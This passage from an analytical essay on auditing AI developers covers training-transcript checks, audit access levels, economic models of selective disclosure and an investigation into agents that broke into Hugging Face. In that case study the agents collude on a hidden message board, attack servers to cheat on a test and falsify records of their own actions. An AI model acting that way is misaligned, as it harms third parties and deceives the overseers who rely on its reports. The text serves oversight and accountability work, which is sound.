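Choi and colleagues' tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and they caught every attack that had been published on earlier schemes. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the tests are provably secure, and they acknowledge that an auditor will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. This is a serious gap because a few items may be enough for some purposes. Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 demonstration chats to plant behaviours,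 but did so in a separate final stage of training, which an auditor could choose to re-run.

The evidence that auditors can check a training transcript comes from small models, such as GPT-2. The developer must fix the data order and save the seeds before training starts, so auditors cannot use the method on a system whose developer did not do so. The auditor also sees the weights and the data, which few developers would accept. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, so that the auditor learns only the results. Even a perfect transcript accounts for only one training run, and ruling out others would require tamper-resistant records from the chips.

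### Finding the cause of a behaviour

An auditor can check a transcript to find out whether the developer trained the model as it said. After an incident, the auditor also wants to know which part of the training produced the behaviour, and the developer may not know either. METR published a proposal for investigating such causes on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them in depth.

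Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. Then they would look for the cause. They would check whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results, strengthened the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

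METR asks for the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, and interviews with staff. Investigators would also run AI classifiers over the training data to count similar incidents.

The most demanding step is ablation, which means repeating training with part of the data removed. If the agents broke into servers because some training tasks had rewarded cheating, a model trained without those tasks should do it less. That result would be much stronger evidence of a cause than a suspicious passage in the data. Retraining a frontier model from scratch costs about as much as the original training, so investigators would probably repeat only the later stages or use a smaller model, where the behaviour may not arise in the same way. Results also vary between runs, so one comparison may mislead. If two sets of tasks each teach the same habit,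 removing either one alone may change nothing, and investigators could wrongly rule out both. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones first.

Testing a finished model cannot replace checking how it was trained, because different training histories can lead to the same behaviour. A model may cheat because training rewarded cheating, or because it learned to persist and then misunderstood the limits of its task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes a similar point in its case for "model forensics", arguing that a bad action is not enough to show that a model is misaligned, and that researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

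An audit of the finished model may also miss problems that arose before it was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR investigated that incident at OpenAI's offices in the summer, but earlier episodes during training were outside the investigation's scope, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

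## What an adversarial auditor must be allowed to do

METR proposed a broad investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI allowed a narrower one. How much the difference matters depends on what an outsider needs to challenge a claim. Challenging a claim means trying to prove it false by a method that would probably succeed if it were false.

An auditor has to settle on a question, gather evidence, interpret it and tell people the result. A developer that controls any one of these steps can often protect a false claim without touching the others. An adversarial auditor therefore needs to be able to do eight things:

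1. Choose the questions. Otherwise the developer can steer the audit away from the false claim, as HireVue could by setting the scope of its own audit.
2. Choose the evidence. Otherwise the auditor sees whatever fits the developer's understanding of events, which can be wrong even when it is honest.
3. Query the system itself. From records alone, the auditor learns what the system did but can't test what it would do in other circumstances.
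4. Check that the records are complete and unaltered. A log with the incriminating entries missing looks like the log of an uneventful week.
5. Speak freely to staff. Logs seldom show why someone made a decision, and employees who expect trouble for talking will not volunteer it.
6. Have enough time and expertise. Without them, the auditor finds the obvious problems and misses the ones a developer would bother to hide.
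7. Take no money from anyone with a stake in the result. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to stop looking early.
8. Publish without the developer's approval. If the developer can block a bad report, a good one tells readers little, because they would never have seen the alternative.

One missing requirement can undermine the whole audit. As a rough calculation, suppose the auditor has an independent 90% chance of getting past each of the eight obstacles. The audit then exposes a false claim about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If the developer cuts one of those chances to 10%, the figure falls to about 5%. Real audits are more forgiving, since an employee may mention a record that the developer left out, but an auditor can't count on that.

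Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, which weigh against some of the permissions listed. To address these concerns, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or under non-disclosure agreements, and that an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. They would also let the company correct factual errors at set points and put its objections on record. These arrangements restrict what the auditor can do with secrets but leave the conclusions to the auditor.

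The rule about money is hard to follow because there are so few frontier developers. In other industries, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence, and a specialist in frontier AI would struggle to keep every client below that share. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to evaluate it from the inside, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

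Expertise is scarce too. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers even though it has raised money to pay them, as reported in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

### Two scales for outside access

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), by the access each requires and the problems it can detect.

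| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of one system and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, internal documents, computing records, interviews across the company | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
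| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independently chosen teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques and compromised chip supply chains |

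One estimate, offered as a very uncertain guess, puts the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, and audits at the upper two levels at several million dollars a year.

An auditor at AAL-1 accepts most of what the company says, and one at AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. An adversarial auditor can't rely on either assumption. AAL-3 is the first level that meets most of the eight requirements, because the auditor can look into any area of concern, interview all relevant staff and account for the company's computing power. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

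The lower levels can be enough to disprove a claim, so the level matters mainly when the auditor finds nothing. Even then, a good audit of one product reveals little about the research models, previews and internal tools the company runs alongside it, a gap that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, break access down differently. They separate access to the model, information about the model, and time, then combine the three into access levels:

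- AL1 gives the evaluator black-box access, including versions without refusals, and basic information about training and safeguards.
- AL2 adds training the model on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind each word of output, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests.
- AL3 adds full access to the model's internal activity, a breakdown of the training data, and the developer's complete internal test reports.

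The first two levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 requires more. Actual evaluations have often been much shorter. For example, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

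One kind of access can partly make up for another. An evaluator who sees word probabilities needs fewer samples for an accurate estimate, which saves time. But even having the whole training dataset does not make a backdoor easy to find by querying the model, and deeper access is of little use if the evaluator has no time to use it.

Charnock and colleagues' scheme makes it easy to describe the access a developer granted, and an evaluator could use it to show that an offer of "deep access" amounts to AL1 for a week. It does not cover who chooses the questions, who pays or who approves the report. It also assumes the developer has put forward a model for testing, and lets the developer choose among the options.

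### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case for testing the list. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and methods in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an improvised message board, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to cheat on the test they were taking. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

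On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last of the seven topics. The other six closely matched questions METR had publicly proposed the day before. The agreement left out three of METR's other topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

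OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July onwards. The scope excluded two activities that OpenAI reported: agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

The investigators expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there over three visits, ending on 16 August. They could not query the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they requested datasets and worked with what they received. They questioned nine of OpenAI's researchers in some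 depth.

The investigators had six days, well short of the few weeks at AAL-1 or the 20 business days at AL1, and even at those levels the auditor can query the model. Yet they read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work inside the company, including the agents' raw reasoning. An evaluator who tests a finished product doesn't see comparable material.

### Who picked the transcripts

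On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a reconstructed portion of the message board. After they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further selected transcripts and, late on the last day, the full copy of the board. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how it had put the data together or how much was missing.

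On the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had built the set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. That is a sensible way to find out how the agents got in, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to mislead anyone. But the investigators were studying how the agents had organised themselves, and they could not tell from the selected transcripts which agents the search had missed.

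The investigators had already sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data on 3 August. They offered to carry on without it as long as they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble. OpenAI collected a bigger set only after a test during the second visit showed how large the gaps were.

OpenAI built the new set with one simple search, pulling every transcript of the two models taking that test between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set and brought the total to about 1,300. Anyone can write down such a rule and repeat it with the same result, and nobody has to decide which transcripts are important. Its mistakes are also easier to predict. It will miss agents that never used the board and agents whose records of using it are missing.

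The larger set of transcripts changed the findings. After the second visit, Wijk and colleagues were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With the new transcripts, they could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them and work out the order of events. They discovered that agents had successfully falsified some of their own records, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. They also learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was a name used by more than one agent, and that one of those agents had coordinated much of the work. All the graphs and most of the analysis in the published report come from the third visit. If OpenAI had held them to the two days, they would have based the report on a minority of the evidence without knowing how small that minority was.

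### Tracing 100 messages

The test that exposed the gap required two records of the same events. An agent that posted a message on the board should have left a matching action in its own transcript. During the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for each one's author. Fifteen of the 100 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search identified who wrote only three of them.

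Three out of 15 is a rough measurement, consistent at 95% confidence with true coverage anywhere from about 4% to 48%. But it rules out a nearly complete set, which was what the investigators needed to know. OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale, drawing 2,000 messages and narrowing them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack. It identified who wrote 25% of them and, allowing for authors the search had missed, estimated coverage at roughly 30%. On 12 August it sent the investigators this result, which reflected poorly on its own selection, and invited them back.

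On the third visit, the investigators repeated the test with the larger set and 100 messages from the week of the attack. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the last one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That estimate is fair, though with one failure in 100 the missing share could still be nearly 5%. Because some transcripts ended early or had gaps, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

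The test can detect omissions because the agents wrote the board while OpenAI's software logged the transcripts, so a missing transcript leaves messages on the board from an agent with no transcript. To fool the test, a developer would have to remove the same agents from both records. OpenAI supplied both, so the test could not rule that out, but it made careless omissions visible and deliberate ones much harder to hide.

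Tracing messages on the board would also miss any agent that communicated only by other routes. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the same internal system went through the board, but the investigators did not check that figure carefully. Agents had also gained administrative control of the system that held the board before OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that any agent had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out.

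A complete set of records can still contain false ones. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, included entries that an agent had falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment. They saw no cases of intermediate severity, which they took as some evidence that no serious cover-up had happened. But a good enough forgery would not have shown up in the transcripts.

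Auditors could adapt the tracing test to search for a withheld system. An auditor with access to a cloud provider's usage records could draw 100 of the developer's chip-hours at random, ask the developer which project each one served, and check the answers against that project's logs. If an undeclared model had used 5% of the developer's chip-hours, the sample would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. The developer could still attribute the model's chip-hours to an invented project, but it would have to fabricate that project's logs too.

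### Analysis by a model under investigation

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, and three people had six days to read them. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered the other 5% or so of the attackers. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free use and raised their rate limit tenfold between the first visit and the third.

The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More subtly, the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and the analysis agent described it without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked a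 second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, since the other attackers had approved the change. Wijk told reporters that the model's analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. The risk of an undetected lie is greatest for their more reassuring findings. For instance, their conclusion that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans depends on the same model's reading of the transcripts. A second reading by another developer's model would have been an obvious check, since that model would be less likely to have the same bias in the agents' favor.

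More people and more time would also have helped. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. They ran 12 searches for particular kinds of behaviour across all the transcripts, but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from several of them.

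### Who approved the report

Under the terms agreed at the start, the investigators could describe the scope and conditions of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited the published report to 30 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

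OpenAI's influence on the report went beyond protecting its secrets. Between 1 and 21 August, the investigators sent it six versions and changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

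Set against the eight requirements, the investigation looks like this:

| Requirement | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Choose the questions | Partly: six resembled METR's own, but OpenAI set the dates and major topics were out of scope |
| Choose the evidence | Not at first; largely by the third visit, through requests |
| Query the system | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, not the model mainly responsible |
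| Check the records | Largely, for one week of activity |
| Speak freely to staff | Partly: nine researchers, whom the investigators found forthcoming |
| Time and expertise | An expert team, but six days and heavy reliance on AI |
| No interested payer | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's model |
| Publish without approval | No: OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

### The argument over independence

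Critics say OpenAI controlled the investigation of itself. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI dictated the terms and that an account of a single week may not have told the full story of a two-month episode. In November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the investigation "not exactly a complete study" and cited Greenblatt's own remark that the AI analysis was often wrong or overconfident.

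Free credits and friendly staff do not solve the problem of the auditor's incentives. OpenAI decides whether METR gets to investigate the next incident, which gives METR a reason to be gentle even if nobody pays it, and Wijk and colleagues concede that they felt something like this. The company can also tell the public that independent experts examined the incident, and most people will not read a 91-page report to find out what the experts could not examine. No law entitled the experts to more access, and even reporting such incidents is voluntary, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam told reporters.

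The investigators thought that OpenAI had set "an excellent precedent". It let outsiders in while its own investigation was under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered questions from people who might embarrass it. When the investigators showed that their evidence was incomplete, OpenAI confirmed this and supplied more. At least one such investigation has followed, by METR into similar incidents at Anthropic.

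The public would also have learned much less without them. OpenAI published its own report the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that it was less technical than Hugging Face's account and included neither the agents' actual messages nor the prompt OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's report covered the whole two months, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it.

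Both sides have a point, and they are mostly talking about different parts of the work. The findings about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July deserve a good deal of trust, because the investigators ran a completeness test that embarrassed OpenAI and led to better evidence. But the investigation gives no independent support to OpenAI's claims about why the models behaved as they did, how often such things happen, or whether the problem has been fixed. A developer has the most to lose on those questions, and OpenAI had a say in whether anyone asked them. An adversarial auditor would have needed at least the right to add questions prompted by the evidence.

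In October, METR asked that evaluators of unreleased models have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. The agreements that OpenAI signed with METR and three other groups in November partly meet this request. Apollo Research's terms do not let OpenAI redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will still choose which employees Apollo's team can interview.

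## What silence and selective disclosure reveal

OpenAI chose the first transcripts given to the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, but the investigators could ask for more. Most outsiders cannot ask for more than the safety report a developer publishes, so they have to guess why it leaves things out. Economists have studied this kind of guessing since about 1980, usually with salesmen and company managers as examples, in models where the better-informed side can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

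### Why silence ought to give a developer away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical monopolist selling boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. The seller can say nothing or something vague like "at least three apples", but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later and demand their money back.

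If a seller says nothing about how many apples are in a box, a sensible buyer concludes that it is empty, since a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Because buyers assume the worst that a statement allows, the seller does best to tell the whole truth. Economists call this unravelling. In Grossman's model, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

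The same thing happens with safety results. Suppose many developers have scores spread evenly between 0 (dangerous) and 1 (safe), and the public rates each silent developer at the average of all the silent ones. If only developers above 0.9 publish, the silent ones average 0.45. Everyone between 0.45 and 0.9 then gains by publishing, which lowers the silent average to 0.225. The average keeps halving in this way until silent developers are rated zero. Smith takes his Stanford students through the same steps with their own grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

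Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version. In his model, a salesman has many pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If buyers respond sensibly to every report they could receive, the salesman discloses everything that bears on the purchase.

Real developers publish much less than that, because the argument needs several things to be true at once:

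- The developer cannot fake the evidence. Anyone can count apples, but a safety score depends on how hard the testers tried.
- Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
- The audience knows that the evidence exists. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted. Milgrom's buyers can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is the completeness problem that nuclear inspectors face.
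- The audience is sceptical enough to assume the worst.
- Everyone whose opinion matters to the developer agrees on which results are good. A high hacking score may please a military customer and alarm a regulator. Smith's notes cite a model in which good news also invites a damaging reaction from someone else, and there a firm may disclose only its middling results, so silence can cover the best ones too.

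Developers usually explain their silence by the cost of disclosure, and this explanation has some force. Smith's notes include a model, due to the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia, in which publishing costs a fixed amount c. A developer then publishes only if its score exceeds the rating for silence by at least c. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone below 2c stays silent and the audience rates them at c. When c is 0.1, only the worst fifth are silent. When c is 0.3, everyone up to 0.6 is silent, including many with respectable scores, and when c is 0.5 nobody publishes. A developer therefore gains by exaggerating its cost of disclosure. An auditor should ask for the cost of publishing each item, since a test score rarely reveals as much as a training recipe.

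In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player decided whether to show a piece of information to another. Senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety reports get very little feedback of that kind, since they seldom learn what a developer left out.

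### A developer that may have nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would cost their firm nothing to release. One answer is that the audience cannot be sure a manager has any information. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none.

To put this into numbers, keep the safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, but let p be the probability that a developer has a score to show. Developers without one have average systems, worth 1/2. Call the audience's rating of silence t. Developers with a score publish it only if it is above t, so there are two kinds of silent developer. Some have no score (probability 1−p, average 1/2), and others are hiding one below t (probability p × t, average t/2). The rating of silence has to equal the average over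 both:

t = [(1−p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] / [(1−p) + p × t]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1−p)t − (1−p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = s/(1+s), where s = √(1−p)

If there are 100 developers and p is 0.75, then 75 have a score and 25 do not. The formula gives t = 1/3, so the 25 developers with scores below 1/3 hide them. The silent group therefore contains 25 developers with no score, who would average 1/2 if tested, and 25 hiding scores that average 1/6. The average for the whole group is 1/3, which equals t. An auditor who suspects a silent developer of hiding a score has a 1/2 chance of being right. In general that chance is 1−s.

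| Probability that the developer has a score (p) | How the audience rates silence (t) | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 11% |
| Near 0 | 0.5 | Near 0 |

For a product on sale, p is close to 1 because everyone assumes that the developer has tested it. For an unacknowledged system, p also depends on whether the audience believes the system exists. If the audience sees a 30% chance that it exists, and a 90% chance that the developer would have tested such a system, p is 0.27 and the audience expects a silent developer's score to be about 0.46. For the known product, it would expect only 0.09. A developer with a score of 0.2 would therefore publish it for the known product but withhold it for the unacknowledged system. Hiding a system makes it easier to withhold poor test results,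 even if the audience understands how developers behave.

Silence probably protects developers more than Dye's model implies. Dye's uninformed manager still has a firm of average value, but a developer with no secret system has no danger to disclose, so it scores 1 in this example. With that change, a silent developer at p = 0.75 gets a score of about 0.55 instead of 0.33, which is higher than the average system would get if everyone published.

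An auditor can make a developer's silence less protective without seeing any test results, by raising p. Chip counts, building permits and leaks all help, and a victim's report can raise p to near certainty in a day. The developer could also raise p voluntarily. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) sees value in developers disclosing whether and how they have stress-tested the safeguards on internal models. Even a bare statement that the tests took place would help, because readers would know that results exist and could assume the worst if the developer didn't publish them. For the same reason, a developer with bad results will not want to make that statement, and the paper expects reluctance where the evidence points to weak safeguards.

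Keeping outside reviews secret can make a developer's silence hard to interpret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers an option under which the public never learns that a review took place. This may persuade more developers to let reviewers in, but a developer could then withhold a damning report and look exactly like one that nobody had reviewed. Announcing the review before it starts would prevent this, though fewer developers would volunteer. Even then, the developer might be able to water down the report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the 12 developers it examined had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

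Timing can reveal that a developer was withholding information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information that is less bad than investors feared, they probably had it all along. An auditor who sees a reassuring test result appear the day after a leak should therefore ask when the test was run. If it was run before the leak, the developer had been withholding the result, but if it was run afterward, the result may be honest, though hurried.

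A legal duty to disclose may not prevent withholding, because penalties can backfire. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that sellers disclose less often when damages for withholding rise or when courts are more likely to catch them.

### Who picks the evidence

Most developers publish some results and leave out others, and the value of what they publish depends on who chose the results.

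Suppose a developer has ten test results, three of them bad, and an auditor may look at five. If the developer chooses which five, it can hide all three bad results. If the auditor draws five at random, only 21 of the 252 possible draws avoid all the bad results, so the auditor sees at least one with probability 11/12.

Five good results are also weaker evidence when the developer picks them than when they are drawn at random. Suppose the auditor starts with no idea how many of the ten results are bad, so that every number from 0 to 10 is equally likely. After five good results from a random draw, the auditor should expect about 0.7 bad ones among the ten. If the developer picked the five, the auditor should expect 2.5, because the developer has proved only that at least five good results exist.

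Milgrom considered a buyer with time for only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman shows the k best. Because the buyer knows N, he can allow for this by assuming that every hidden piece is no better than the worst one shown. If test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best five out of ten average 0.73 and the best five out of twenty average 0.86, even though the models are no different. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't make this correction.

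Selective disclosure has already distorted an AI ranking. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only the one they preferred. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and its experiments on the real ranking confirmed that a company gains from this practice even when the versions are identical. The published scores were misleading, even though the votes were real, because readers didn't know how many other versions had been tested and withheld.

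Including some bad news does not prove that a developer has been candid. In the model of *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), some people honestly report all their evidence, so a strategic person gains by reporting some apparently unfavourable evidence to look like them. Safety reports contain embarrassing episodes, which may be there because the developer reports everything or because a report without any would look suspicious.

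Random sampling, like spot checks of a training transcript, is good at finding common problems and poor at finding rare ones. For rare problems, a targeted search works better, for example by asking first for the tests that the developer repeated or stopped early. The auditor also has to sample from a complete list. If a developer leaves its three bad results off a list of ten, a random sample of the other seven will miss them. This is why the investigators at OpenAI had to trace messages back to their authors before they could trust the transcripts.

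### When there is time to check one thing

An auditor may have time to verify only one of several claims. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out which one to check. In its model, a speaker knows two facts and always wants the listener to say yes. The listener wants to say yes only when the facts justify it, and can check at most one of them. Because the listener cannot punish lies, every speaker will claim that the facts justify a yes.

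In their main example the facts are two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the speaker deserves a yes if they add up to at least 1. For an auditor, these could be a model's scores on two safety tests. Three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | How often the auditor decides wrongly |
|---|---|
| Ignore the developer, check test one, accept a score of 1/2 or more | 1/4 |
| Ask for both scores, check one at random, accept if the developer told the truth about it | 1/4 |
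| Accept if the developer can show a score of at least 2/3 on either test | 1/6 |

Random checking does badly here because an undeserving developer can lie about one score and go undetected half the time. Letting the developer choose the test is the best possible rule, but it still wrongly rejects a developer with two scores of 0.6 and wrongly accepts one with scores of 0.7 and 0.1.

The case for random draws still holds. Letting the developer pick the evidence is safe here only because the auditor has set a high bar in advance and knows that there are exactly two scores. A developer that had secretly run 20 tests would almost certainly have a score above 2/3, so the rule would accept nearly every developer.

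Random checks are better for some other claims. Suppose a model either passes or fails each of three tests, every combination of results is equally likely, and the developer claims at least two passes. The best rule is to have the developer name two tests it says the model passed, then rerun one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The auditor is wrong in 3/16 of cases under this rule, compared with 1/4 under the best rule that doesn't use chance. For claims about two facts, Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the auditor never needs more randomness than a fair coin toss. They also proved that at least one of two crude rules, rejecting everyone or checking one fact at random, keeps the error rate to 1/3 or less.

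A listener can't verify some claims by checking a single fact. Suppose a speaker claims that two facts have the same value, and each is equally likely to take any of three or more values. Learning one of them doesn't help the listener, who does best to reject the claim every time. A developer makes this kind of claim when it says that the model it tested is the model its staff use. An auditor who can examine only one of the two models has no good reason to accept the claim.

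### Refusing to confirm or deny

A developer can avoid these inferences by giving the same non-answer to every question of a certain kind, whatever the truth, as the CIA did with its Glomar response. The effect is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds after a refusal = odds before × (chance of refusing if the system exists) / (chance of refusing if it does not)

If a developer always refuses to say whether it has a secret system, the audience learns nothing from a refusal. If it instead refuses whenever it has a secret system, but says so nine times out of ten when it has none, a refusal is ten times as likely when there is a secret system as when there isn't. An audience that saw a 20% chance of a secret system before the refusal should see a 71% chance after it. Refusing therefore conceals a secret system only if the developer also refuses when it has nothing to hide.

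Uniform silence harms honest developers. If every developer in the safety example kept silent, the audience would rate each one at 0.5, so a developer whose true score is 0.9 would lose 0.4 and one whose true score is 0.1 would gain 0.4. If a company with no secret system said so, its next refusal to comment would look like an admission, and every rival that stayed silent would come under suspicion.

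Committing to a policy of never publishing results is not evidence of guilt, however. Smith points out that disclosure leaves a firm's average rating unchanged, so if publishing costs anything, a firm that does not yet know its results would prefer to commit never to publish. Once it knows them, a firm with good news wants to break that commitment. Secrecy law binds intelligence agencies to silence, but a company must rely on its own resolve, despite regular opportunities to speak to journalists.

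OpenAI's flat denial about the Hugging Face break-in was useful to the public, but when a company gives reassuring answers, outsiders can infer more from its refusals to comment. An auditor can test for this by checking how many of a developer's past refusals concerned something that later turned out to be harmless. If none did, a reply such as "we don't comment on unreleased models" is some evidence that the answer is yes.

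An honest developer with a good reason for secrecy may still be able to earn trust by offering a warranty. Grossman also considered products whose quality a seller cannot demonstrate but whose failures everyone can see. The seller can offer a warranty, much as a lawyer who cannot prove his skill can charge little for a lost case and a lot for a won one, and buyers then suspect anyone who offers less than full cover. A developer that cannot safely reveal a dangerous capability could likewise promise to pay for any harm the model does. But the promise has value only if victims notice the harm and can trace it, and the developer can afford to pay. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into would have received nothing under a warranty until Anthropic found the break-ins in its own records.

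## Showing withheld evidence to a trusted reviewer

A warranty helps only after something has gone wrong. A developer with a good reason for secrecy may want people to believe it beforehand. It can try to persuade them by showing its evidence to a trusted reviewer, an outsider who agrees to keep the evidence confidential and tells the public what they concluded.

The developer normally supplies some evidence, and the reviewer asks for more and writes a draft. The developer then marks what has to stay secret, and the reviewer publishes the rest. Readers cannot check the conclusion against the evidence, so they have to judge whether the reviewer saw enough to notice a false claim and was free to say so.

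### Reviewing a report with passages removed

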